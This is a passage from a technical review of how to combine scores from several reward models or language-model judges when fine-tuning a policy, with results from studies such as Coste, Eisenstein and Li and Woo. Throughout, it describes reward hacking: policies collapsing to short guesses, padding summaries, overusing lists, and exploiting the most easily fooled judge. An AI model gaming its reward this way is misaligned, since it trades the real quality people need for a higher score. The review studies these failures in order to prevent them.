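One constant may also not fit the whole scale. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the ENEM essays 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. Errors in the human scores exaggerate this pattern, so Sunkavalli checked it on four sets of English essays that each had two human scorers. The judges compressed the scale in two sets, did not in a third, and stretched it in the fourth. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) allows for such distortions with isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that can be flat but never falls. Where the curve is flat,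 different scores get the same value, and GRPO can't learn from these ties.

A developer can also use human scores to predict quality from each judge's scores separately and then add the predictions, which works better than standardising. In the earlier example, where the judges' correlations with quality were 0.9 and 0.1, this would give their standardised scores weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The total's correlation with quality would be 0.90, compared with 0.68 for equal weights.

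The developer has to repeat the calibration whenever a judge changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same ENEM essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rescoring 20 fixed essays was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes Sunkavalli studied, but detecting the smallest change, of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

### Averages that resist broken outputs

Calibration doesn't help when a judge occasionally returns something unusable and the program records a 0. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found that this happened in 0.6% of cases on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the smallest judge failed 33% of the time. They replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. To find it, the program starts from the mean, weights each judge's score by one over its distance from the current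 estimate, takes the weighted average as the new estimate and repeats.

When judges each give a single score, this method is the same as the ordinary median. The two differ when judges score several attributes at once. Suppose accuracy and clarity both deserve 2.5 out of 5, but a broken judge gives 0 for accuracy and 5 for clarity. Each score might look plausible by itself, but the pair is far from the other judges' scores, so it gets little weight.

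Acharya and colleagues tested the method with 13 judges on three datasets, corrupting up to half of the scores. When corrupted judges gave each attribute either the lowest or the highest score at random, the geometric median was about 19% more accurate than the mean. The mean was better when there were only ordinary random errors. For three judges with independent normal errors of variance *s*², the median of their scores on one attribute has a variance of about 0.45*s*², compared with 0.33*s*² for the mean.

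As with the ordinary median, two broken judges out of three can determine the result. The median also doesn't correct for differences in level. If one judge is always harsh, another always lenient and the third always in between, the median depends only on the third judge's score. When the program can detect a broken output, it is simpler to run the judge again.

### Learning the weights

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) trained small models to predict a preference score from the scores of ten judges, each with its own rubric. The target preference scores came from a language model playing 14 personas, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive. A small neural network explained 57.8% of the variation in these target scores, compared with 49.8% for the mean of the ten judges and 35.3% for the best single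 judge.

Some of this gain would be useless in training. Sprejer and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the labels, one from the judges' mean and one from the best judge, and the better line explained 54.4% of the variance in the labels. If that was the line from the mean, as seems likely, more than half of the network's advantage came from a rescaling that can't change which answer scores highest.

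The learned models had a clearer advantage when the researchers distorted the judges' scales without changing the order of their scores. The mean then lost up to 40% of its explanatory power, while the learned models stayed fairly stable. But learned models also give little weight to qualities that the labels don't reflect. The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the predictions, so training a policy on such a reward would do little to discourage harmful answers.

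*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) varies the judges' weights from answer to answer. Six small judges each give a probability to every possible score, and a small network sets each judge's weight for that answer. The system then combines the probabilities with a weighted geometric mean, so a very low probability from one judge can sharply lower the combined probability. If one judge gives the top score a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, their equally weighted geometric mean is 0.03, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.45.

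Over ten combinations of dataset and score scale, the system's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human labels, compared with 0.304 when the six judges had equal weights. The best single judge in each combination and fixed weights that allowed for correlated errors both averaged 0.341, but the system's gain over these two was inconclusive. With six more combinations included, the system beat the best single judge in 12 of 16, by 0.039 on average. The system needs labelled examples for training, and a policy might learn to write answers that make it give more weight to the most easily fooled judge.

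Researchers have mostly tested these repairs by measuring how well the combined scores agree with labels on a fixed set of answers. Sunkavalli, Acharya and colleagues, Sprejer and colleagues and Liu, James and colleagues didn't fine-tune a policy on the repaired scores. There is less evidence from fine-tuning, and it includes a failure of score averaging in *EVOLM*. The most accurate single judge often doesn't train the best policy, so the most accurate combination may not either.

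### When one standard is easier to meet

Rescaling can't help if the judges apply different standards. When one judge rewards full explanations and another rewards brevity, their scores measure different qualities. Averaging the scores determines how much of a gain in one quality makes up for a loss in the other, and the policy will learn the easiest way to raise the average.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this problem, combining different objectives, such as correctness and brevity, rather than several judges' scores for one quality. Their results apply to a panel of judges only to the extent that the judges' standards differ in a similar way.

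In their mathematical model, an answer can earn a hard reward for being correct and an easy one for being short, each worth 0 or 1. The policy chooses between three behaviours:

- Guessing always gives a short answer, which is also correct with probability η.
- Reasoning gives an answer that is both correct and short with probability η. Otherwise, the answer is long, and is correct with probability ρ.
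- Doing neither earns nothing.

The table shows the average reward when η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9. The last column is for a gated rule, which gives 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct long one and 1 for a correct short one.

| Behaviour | Correct | Short | Mean | Maximum | Minimum | Gated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10% | 100% | 0.550 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Reasoning | 91% | 10% | 0.505 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.505 |

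The mean and the maximum both favour guessing, even though reasoning is correct nine times as often. A long correct answer earns exactly as much as a short wrong one, and reasoning sometimes fails while guessing always earns the brevity reward. If *R*(0) is the reward for meeting neither standard and *R*(1) the reward for meeting exactly one, guessing is ahead by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ)( *R*(1) − *R*(0) )

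Li, Woo and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then leads the policy to guess every time, even if it starts out mostly reasoning. The theorem requires η and ρ to be below 1. The combining rule must also treat the two rewards alike, never give a lower combined reward for meeting an additional standard, and give a higher one for meeting one standard than for meeting neither. The sum, the mean and the maximum all meet these conditions. The proof concerns one prompt and unlimited training, and the change can be slow. With the values in the table and a policy that starts out nine times as likely to reason as to guess, guessing takes about 10,000 steps to reach 99%.

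The minimum fails the last condition, because meeting only one standard earns no reward. In this model, both behaviours have the same expected minimum, since each is both correct and short with probability η. The appendix covers a case with exactly these rewards, in which the behaviour that was more likely at the start wins. If η is 0, the minimum is always 0 and the policy learns nothing.

### The brevity experiment

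Li, Woo and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems for 500 steps. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for any response under 200 tokens. They tested each trained policy on 1,498 new problems and measured pass@4, the share of problems solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Share both correct and short |
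|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Mean of the two | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Each normalised in the group, then added | 0.217 | 9 | 0.202 |
| Gated rule | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

With every rule except the gated one, adding a brevity reward produced a policy that wrote only nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. The untrained model scored even lower, probably because most of its answers ran into the 512-token limit. Compared with training on correctness alone, the gated rule lowered pass@4 by about five points and made answers 44% shorter. Li, Woo and colleagues didn't train with the maximum.

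The mean and the minimum seem to have failed for different reasons. By guessing, the policy trained on the mean received an average reward of about 0.60, more than the 0.57 that the gated rule's policy would have received under the mean. The average minimum is the share of answers that are both correct and short. It was 0.205 for the policy trained on the minimum and 0.332 for the gated rule's policy, so training on the minimum did not find a policy that scores much better under the minimum itself. A likely reason is that the minimum gives no credit for a long correct answer, so the policy has little chance to learn to reason first and shorten its answers later.

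Reducing the weight on brevity to 10% didn't help either, partly because of how GRPO normalises rewards. In a group with no correct answers, a short answer earns 0.1 and a long one 0, and GRPO treats this gap the same as a gap of 1. In a second experiment, which gave the easy reward to any negative final answer, the same 90–10 weighting preserved accuracy in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in a 1.7-billion-parameter one. A KL penalty didn't solve the brevity problem, since the policy still guessed with β at 0.01 and hardly learned anything with β at 1.

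The collapse doesn't always happen. When Li, Woo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with a brevity reward, both the mean and the minimum produced policies that reasoned within the shorter limit. These policies got 55% to 62% of answers right, compared with 77% after training on correctness alone.

The gated rule works only if the developer knows which reward should come first. To choose it, Li, Woo and colleagues trained briefly on each reward separately and gave priority to the one that moved the policy least from its starting point, measured per token. This test picked correctness every time, but they caution that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward. With a panel of judges, a developer could use the same idea by counting a style judge's score only when an accuracy judge passes the answer. The method doesn't cover cases where several judges deserve priority or none does.

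### The worst-off group of people

Differences in standards can also be legitimate, as when groups of people want different things from a model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, address this with a minimum that is easy to confuse with the minimum over judges. Leaving out the KL penalty, the two objectives are:

minimum over judges: maximise the average over answers of [ the lowest judge's score for that answer ]

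MaxMin-RLHF: maximise the lowest, over groups of people, of [ that group's average reward over all answers ]

Suppose one group scores joking answers 10 and plain ones 0, another group does the opposite, and both score a bland compromise 4. If the policy always writes the compromise, every answer has a minimum of 4, and each group's average is also 4. If it writes joking and plain answers equally often, every answer has a minimum of 0, but each group's average is 5. Taking the minimum for each answer therefore favours the compromise, while MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the lowest group average, favours the mixture.

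Chakraborty and colleagues sort people into groups by their preferences and train a reward model for each group. At each training step, they find the group with the lowest average reward and train the policy on that group's reward model. Reward models have no fixed zero, so an arbitrary constant can affect which group counts as worst off. Taking the minimum over judges has the same scale problem.

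The experiments used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 imitating the people. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's preferences 72% of the time and the minority's only 42%. A policy trained on such a reward model beat the untrained one 55% of the time by the majority's preferences and 45% by the minority's. A policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF on equal numbers from each group beat the untrained one 57.5% and 60% of the time, respectively. The test used only 50 prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

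This is evidence for protecting a minority whose preferences deserve weight, but not for using the lowest score as the reward for each answer, because a judge's low score may be a mistake.

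## Mean against minimum in ensembles of trained reward models

An ensemble's lowest score can correctly warn of a bad response or can be a mistake, depending on how the members err, so experiments are needed to show whether training on the minimum or the mean produces a better policy. Most of the controlled comparisons use trained reward models instead of prompted judges. The two main ones, both from late 2023, reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues found that using the minimum stopped reward hacking in a case where using the mean didn't. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually at least as good as the minimum, and that some reward hacking persisted with their ensembles.

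### Five copies and a stand-in for the truth

To detect reward hacking, a researcher has to know how good each answer really is. Coste and colleagues scored up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, far too many for human raters, so they treated the score from a reward model with seven billion parameters as each answer's true quality.

Their policy, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and the stand-in marked the better answer in each pair. They then trained five reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same pairs. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data. Human annotators often disagree about which answer is better, so in a second version of the experiment the researchers reversed 25% of the labels.

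They compared a single reward model's score with the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised mean of all five models' scores. They tested each in best-of-n and in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that improves the policy in many small steps. Most of the PPO runs took 3,000 steps.

### What wrong labels changed

In best-of-n, the mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised mean all beat the average single reward model. The true score of the chosen answers was about 30% higher with correct labels and up to about 75% higher when 25% of the labels were wrong. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary and these percentages depend on it, so the shape of the curves is more informative. With correct labels, none of the three rules led to overoptimisation. With wrong labels, the true score eventually fell as n grew under the mean, but not under the other two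 rules.

The final answers were closer in quality than this suggests. With wrong labels and the 44-million-parameter reward models, answers chosen by the mean beat those chosen by a single reward model 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the minimum. The variance-penalised mean had a clearer advantage in PPO than in best-of-n, as these win rates against single reward models show (all with wrong labels):

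| Method | Size of each reward model | Mean | Variance-penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The minimum reached 57.9% in PPO with the smallest reward models, close to the variance-penalised mean.

In PPO without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With wrong labels, the mean did best with a coefficient of 0.1. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to avoid overoptimisation, which restricted the policy enough to lower its true score.

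The mean apparently did worse because the policy trained on it moved towards answers that some of the reward models overrated. With wrong labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5-fold during PPO under the mean, but only by about 20% under the variance-penalised mean.

A developer couldn't easily have avoided overoptimisation by choosing a better single reward model. In best-of-n, the model that fitted held-out pairs worst didn't lead to it, while others that fitted them better did.

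### One formula for the mean and the minimum

The variance-penalised mean subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean, so with λ at 0 it is simply the mean. It might seem that raising λ would move the reward gradually towards the minimum, but it can go well past it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule that stops there:

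*R*(*y*) = −β log( ( e^(−*r*₁(*y*)/β) + … + e^(−*r*ₖ(*y*)/β) ) / *k* )

The formula gives more weight to the reward models with lower scores. The weights minimize the weighted average score plus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence between those weights and equal weights. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the weights almost equal and the reward is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the reward becomes the minimum.

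Hahami and colleagues show that the variance-penalised mean, with λ = 1/(2β), is an approximation to this formula. It is exact if the possible rewards for an answer follow a normal distribution, and close if β is large compared with their spread. In the earlier example, answer C had scores of 10, 5 and 4, with a mean of 6.33:

| β | λ | Exact formula | Variance-penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 6.01 | 5.99 |
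| 1 | 0.5 | 4.78 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4.11 | −28.11 |

With λ at 0.5, the variance-penalised mean is already more than a point below the lowest score anyone gave.

The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the scores. On this 10-point scale, a λ of 0.5 reduces C's mean by 54%. If the same scores ran from 0 to 1, it would reduce the mean by only 5%, because dividing the scores by 10 divides their variance by 100. A developer therefore can't simply copy the value that worked for Coste and colleagues. Subtracting the standard deviation instead, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, avoids this.

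Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, so that λ needs no tuning. With a coefficient of 0.01, λ would be 50, a hundred times the value in Coste and colleagues' main comparison. They also allow separate coefficients and caution that a variance calculated from five scores typically has an error of about 71%. Their theoretical paper explains how the rules are related but doesn't show which one trains a better policy.

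### Different seeds at different stages

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and asked how the members of an ensemble should differ. A reward model learns from a large body of general text (pretraining) before it learns from preferences (fine-tuning). The researchers pretrained five models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per size for each task.

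They used these to build two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble all come from the same pretrained model, much like those of Coste and colleagues, while each member of a pretraining ensemble comes from a different pretrained model.

All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out pairs, but they selected different answers. For example, when a 3-billion-parameter reward model selected the best of 64 summaries for each Reddit post, its selections were 2.21 points better than average by its own scores. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 when measured by those from other runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to one pretraining run or one reward model.

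The next table shows how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary answer from the same policy. The reward models had 3 billion parameters, and a larger reward model, T5-XXL, decided which answer was better. The policy chose from 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies.

| Rule | Summaries, fine-tuning ensemble | Summaries, pretraining ensemble | Replies, fine-tuning ensemble | Replies, pretraining ensemble |
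|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble, under every rule, did better than a single reward model, which averaged 85.3% on summaries and 77.9% on replies. The mean was best in all four columns. Using the minimum instead lowered the result by 0.5 to 2.4 points, with larger drops for pretraining ensembles, whose members differ more. Cautious rules such as the minimum did slightly better than the mean only with smaller reward models on summaries. At 220 million parameters, the minimum of a pretraining ensemble won 72.7% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the mean.

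Eisenstein and colleagues give no reinforcement learning results for the minimum, but they did test the mean minus one standard deviation. The table shows the T5-XXL score of reply-writing policies trained with the smallest reward models.

| Reward | KL coefficient 0.1 | KL coefficient 0.05 | KL coefficient 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
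| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.43 | 1.59 | 0.24 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus one standard deviation | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

With the weakest penalty, every policy lost quality, but the one trained on the mean of a pretraining ensemble lost the least. Penalising disagreement helped the fine-tuning ensemble a little and hurt the pretraining ensemble. Using more varied members mattered much more than using a more cautious rule to combine their scores.

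### Reward hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained policies wrote. In the human preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies contained a list. After training on the mean of a pretraining ensemble, about half of the replies did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the post. On a third task, which rewarded summaries for agreeing with their source, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, so they had fewer chances to be wrong.

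These habits persisted because the reward models shared them. Policies trained on individual members also wrote longer summaries of Reddit posts and shorter, vaguer factual ones. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's disagreement is a good measure of uncertainty for close calls between familiar answers, but not for answers far from the training data. On such answers, all the members can extend the same pattern in the same wrong direction. Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement can't reveal this kind of error.

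Taking the minimum would probably not have prevented the longer summaries, since every member rewarded length. It might have limited the lists, because only three of the five members produced policies that used lists in about half of their replies, and the other two may have rewarded lists less. This is a guess, since the researchers looked for these habits only in policies trained on the mean or on a single reward model.

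### How the two results fit together

The studies reached different conclusions partly because they measured the true quality of answers differently. Coste and colleagues trained their small reward models on the stand-in's labels. If the stand-in overrated long answers and the small models learned to do the same, the experiment would count long answers as truly better. It can therefore detect only errors that the small models don't share with the stand-in.

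Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated policies with T5-XXL, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, and with PaLM-2, a prompted judge that was not trained on that data. For the policies trained by reinforcement learning, PaLM-2's judgments showed more reward hacking than T5-XXL's.

The errors also differed. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which leaves no consistent pattern to learn, so the resulting errors probably depended a lot on each model's seed. The minimum works well against such errors, but it helps little against patterns in human preferences that every member can learn and exaggerate, such as a slight preference for longer summaries.

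Both studies therefore support using an ensemble instead of one reward model. They also suggest that the minimum is most useful when the members are weak or their training labels are poor. Coste and colleagues claim that cautious rules practically eliminate overoptimisation. This holds for errors that differ between the members, but Eisenstein and colleagues' examples show that it does not hold in general.

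### Cheaper ways to get the same protection

An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for scoring. Fu and Xue (2026) found in *UMM-RM* that four reward models took about four times as long as one. Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this increase.

WARM, which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the parameters of several reward models into one model. The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it produces only one score, so the developer can't take a minimum or measure disagreement.

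LoRA ensembles keep one base model and train a small set of extra parameters for each member. This saves memory, but the program still has to run every member on every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a method in which members share everything except their output layers, and reports that it works as well as a full ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members built on the same pretrained model share many of its errors, which is a reason for caution with both methods.

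A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the list of numbers *e* by which the model represents an answer just before its output layer. Their estimate is

uncertainty = *b* × √( *e*ᵀ *M*⁻¹ *e* )

where the matrix *M* summarises the same representations for all the training answers, and *b* is a constant. The estimate is small for answers that resemble the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. Unlike disagreement, it can flag an unfamiliar answer that every member of an ensemble would overrate.

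Zhang and colleagues trained one policy with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, using this estimate as a penalty, and another with an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, using the variance of their scores as the penalty. GPT-4 and human raters preferred the first policy's replies by 39.5% to 31.0%, and its summaries by 64% to 26%. The total sizes were similar, so part of the advantage may come from using one larger model instead of three smaller ones.

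Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the worst case over whole reward models instead of over each answer. Their method finds the output layer, among those compatible with the training data, that gives the policy the lowest average reward, and trains the policy against it. This is less pessimistic than a separate penalty on each answer because one output layer is unlikely to be the worst for every answer at once. MaxMin-RLHF also averages rewards before taking the minimum. Zhang and colleagues' policy beat the one trained with separate penalties by 36.0% to 24.5% on replies and 67% to 30% on summaries. On summaries, much of the gain came from also comparing the policy's answers with good reference answers.

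Fu and Xue merge parts of a reward model instead of whole models. They copy some of its layers eight times, train the copies to specialise, then average them into a single model. They compared policies trained on this merged model with policies trained on ensembles of four reward models, using 1.1 billion parameters per reward model. The best merged version won 28.3% of comparisons against the minimum and lost 11.5%. It won 23.9% and lost 13.7% against the variance-penalised mean, and won 22.0% and lost 17.6% against the mean. The rest were ties. A version with less varied training lost to the mean but beat the other two rules.

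This makes the mean look like the strongest of the three, although Fu and Xue report no direct comparison. The reward models were also weak. On one set of human preferences, a single model chose the better answer only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Later tests

Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help if developers kept retraining the reward model on the policy's new answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. After each round they collected new preferences, trained a new reward model and combined it with the earlier ones.

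With 70-million-parameter reward models, the mean did no better than the latest reward model alone. With 160 million parameters, both the mean and the minimum improved substantially and came close to the best method, which trained a single new reward model each round on all the preferences collected so far. These ensembles differ from the earlier ones because each member learned from a different stage of the policy's development, so the older members' training data did not include the kind of answers the policy now writes.

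*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest later test, which compares the mean with the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation but leaves out the minimum. Disagreement between two 8-billion-parameter reward models had a correlation of −0.05 with the quality of ordinary answers, but −0.70 with the quality of answers written to fool one of the models.

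None of these experiments tested the maximum, so the case against it in reward model ensembles is theoretical. The theory of Hahami and colleagues includes an optimistic version of their formula, which approaches the maximum as β approaches zero, but they recommend the pessimistic version for preventing reward hacking.

### From reward models to prompted judges

No combining rule removes an error that every member makes, and this finding is the most likely to apply to prompted judges, which also share errors even when they come from different companies. Varying the members probably helps with prompted judges too, since judges from different developers differ in training data and architecture as well as in random seed.

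The minimum's advantage in Coste and colleagues' experiments is less likely to carry over to AI judges. Their reward models were trained on the same pairs in the same way, so the models' scores are roughly comparable. Judges can differ so much in severity that the minimum nearly always comes from the same one, as with the two judges that scored Brazilian essays 219 points apart. A reward model also gives an answer the same score every time, whereas a judge can score it differently between calls or fail to return a score, and the minimum passes on every score that is too low by accident.

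The argument for penalising disagreement is that reward models disagree about answers unlike their training data. A prompted judge wasn't trained on a particular set of preference pairs, so it has no comparable boundary between familiar and unfamiliar answers, and its preference for length or for its own style affects ordinary answers too. Today's judges are also far larger than the reward models in the experiments that compared the mean with the minimum, which had at most 3 billion parameters. If the minimum helps mainly when the ensemble's members are weak, capable judges should need it less.

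One experiment with prompted models shows the same limit on averaging. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four small language models judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and the reward was the average log probability they gave to "Yes". The reward was smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

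Averaging logarithms is equivalent to taking a geometric mean, as JudgeMoE does, so a confident objection from one evaluator could lower the reward sharply. The policy still learned to exploit the panel. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which kept changing during training, so the policy might have taken longer to exploit a panel of only independent judges.

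## Fine-tuning on several language-model judges

Combining judges is worth the extra computation if the resulting policy beats the policies trained on each judge alone. Three studies trained policies both on combined scores from language-model judges and on single judges' scores, and one of them compared the mean, the minimum and the maximum directly.

### The three rules compared directly

*Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* trains the policy to imitate the answers in a fixed dataset and uses three other language models to determine how much the policy learns from each answer. Each model scores an answer without a judge prompt, using the average log probability it gives to the answer's tokens, so an answer scores highly if the model could easily have written it.

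The loss for each answer is

−log σ( *r*₀ − *R* )

where *r*₀ is the policy's own average log probability for the answer and *R* is the mean, minimum or maximum of the three models' scores. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning multiplied by a weight:

weight = e^*R* / ( e^*R* + e^(*r*₀) )

Suppose the three models give the tokens of an answer typical probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, and the policy gives them 0.4. The weight is then 0.42 under the mean, 0.20 under the minimum and 0.60 under the maximum. Under the minimum, the policy learns little from an answer if even one model gives its tokens low probabilities.

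The experiment used Mistral-7B as the policy and three datasets of conversations. The table shows average scores over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Scores used | UltraChat | OpenHermes | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 63.34 | 61.94 | 63.67 |
| Zephyr-7B alone | 63.65 | 64.18 | 64.07 |
| Llama-3-8B alone | 63.55 | 64.29 | 64.07 |
| Yi-6B alone | 63.59 | 62.95 | 64.13 |
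| Mean of the three | 63.71 | 63.52 | 64.08 |
| Minimum of the three | 63.61 | 64.13 | 64.05 |
| Maximum of the three | 63.64 | 64.30 | 63.91 |

*Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* recommends the mean, which scored highest of the three rules on two of the three datasets. But it led by only 0.07 and 0.03 points on those two, and it trailed the maximum by 0.78 points on OpenHermes. Averaged over all three datasets, the mean scored lowest, at 63.77, compared with 63.93 for the minimum and 63.95 for the maximum. Its lead on ShareGPT also depends on using the score after the last pass through the data. Its average over several passes is 64.00, which is below the minimum's score.

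On OpenHermes, the minimum and maximum both beat the mean, which is odd because the weight under the mean always lies between the other two. If heavier weights were simply better, or simply worse, the mean should have come second. Random variation between training runs is a more likely explanation. The score of the policy trained on the mean also varied more between passes on this dataset than on the others, with a standard deviation of 0.50.

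This experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer any of the three rules. It also can't show what the minimum is supposed to prevent or what makes the maximum dangerous, because a policy that only imitates fixed answers never searches for answers that the scorers overrate.

### A plain average of two judges

Liu and colleagues let the policy write its own answers. They used the same training recipe as in their comparison of single judges, but trained on two judges' scores at once. The first pair was Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, and the reward was the plain mean of their ratings.

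On HealthBench, the resulting policy scored 0.307, compared with 0.296 for the policy trained with Gemini as the only judge and 0.338 for the one trained with DeepSeek alone. This is slightly below the average of those two scores, 0.317. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 0.363, just above the Gemini policy's 0.360 and the DeepSeek policy's 0.345, but well below the 0.406 achieved with the best single judge.

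This doesn't contradict the mathematical case for averaging, which is about the accuracy of the scores, not the policy trained on them. Still, in medicine, a developer who picked one of the two judges at random would have done about as well as one who used both.

### Weighting judges by their confidence

Liu and colleagues then gave more weight to whichever judge was surer of its rating. This requires the probability that a judge gives to each possible rating, which Gemini's interface doesn't provide, so they paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini. The calculation has three steps:

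1. For each judge, compute the expected rating from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 5, as the Apertus team did.
2. Compute the variance of the rating under the same probabilities. The judge's confidence is 1 / (1 + variance).
3. Average the two expected ratings, weighted by confidence.

Suppose one judge gives a 90% probability to a rating of 4 and 10% to a 5. Its expected rating is 4.1, the variance is 0.09 and the confidence is 0.92. The other judge gives 50% each to a 2 and a 4, so its expected rating is 3.0, the variance is 1 and the confidence is 0.5. The weighted average is 3.71, compared with a plain average of 3.55. The weights can't differ by more than a factor of five, because confidence is at most 1 and at least 0.2, the value when a judge puts half its probability on a 1 and half on a 5.

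Confidence weighting didn't help by itself. The policy scored 0.330 on HealthBench, slightly below the policies trained with either judge alone (0.338 and 0.339). On GPQA it scored 0.372, about halfway between the two single-judge policies (0.345 and 0.400).

### Dropping disputed answers

The second change was to ignore answers on which the two judges strongly disagree. Liu and colleagues divide the gap between the two ratings by the largest gap the scale allows. If the result exceeds a threshold, they replace the answer's reward with the average reward of the answers they kept from the same group. The answer's advantage in GRPO is then zero, so the policy learns nothing from it. With a threshold of 0.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, an answer is ignored when its ratings are more than 1.2 points apart.

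For example, suppose the judges agree on three answers in a group, scoring them 4, 3 and 2, but disagree on the fourth, scoring it 5 and 2. The table shows what happens to the disputed answer under each rule.

| Rule | Reward of the disputed answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.5 | +0.51 |
| Minimum | 2 | −0.90 |
| Maximum | 5 | +1.34 |
| Dropping | 3 | 0 |

When judges disagree about an answer, taking the minimum score counts the disagreement against the answer, taking the maximum ignores the lower scores, and dropping the answer counts the disagreement neither for nor against it.

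Dropping only about 5% of the answers raised the Gemini and DeepSeek pair's HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347, higher than with either judge alone. Combining dropping with confidence weighting for DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini gave the best result, 0.364, against 0.339 for the best single judge. This policy also came first on all seven HealthBench themes, but it was still weak on real emergencies, where it scored 0.034 below the untrained model. On GPQA, the same combination with a threshold of 0.40 scored 0.412.

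Using DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges also cost less than using GPT-4o alone. The judge fees for the run with two judges were $4.46, while the GPT-4o run cost $18.42 and produced a policy that scored 0.335 on HealthBench.

### What the judges disagree about

Dropping disputed answers makes sense if neither judge can be trusted on them. Liu and colleagues looked at some of the dropped answers in later runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the answer argued that overriding her could be justified. DeepSeek gave the answer an expected rating of 1.96, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99.

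In this case DeepSeek was right by the rubric, so dropping the answer discarded a correct low score that the minimum would have used. Confidence weighting would not have helped much either. An expected rating of 4.99 means GPT-4o-mini put nearly all its probability on a 5, so its wrong rating would have received almost the full weight.

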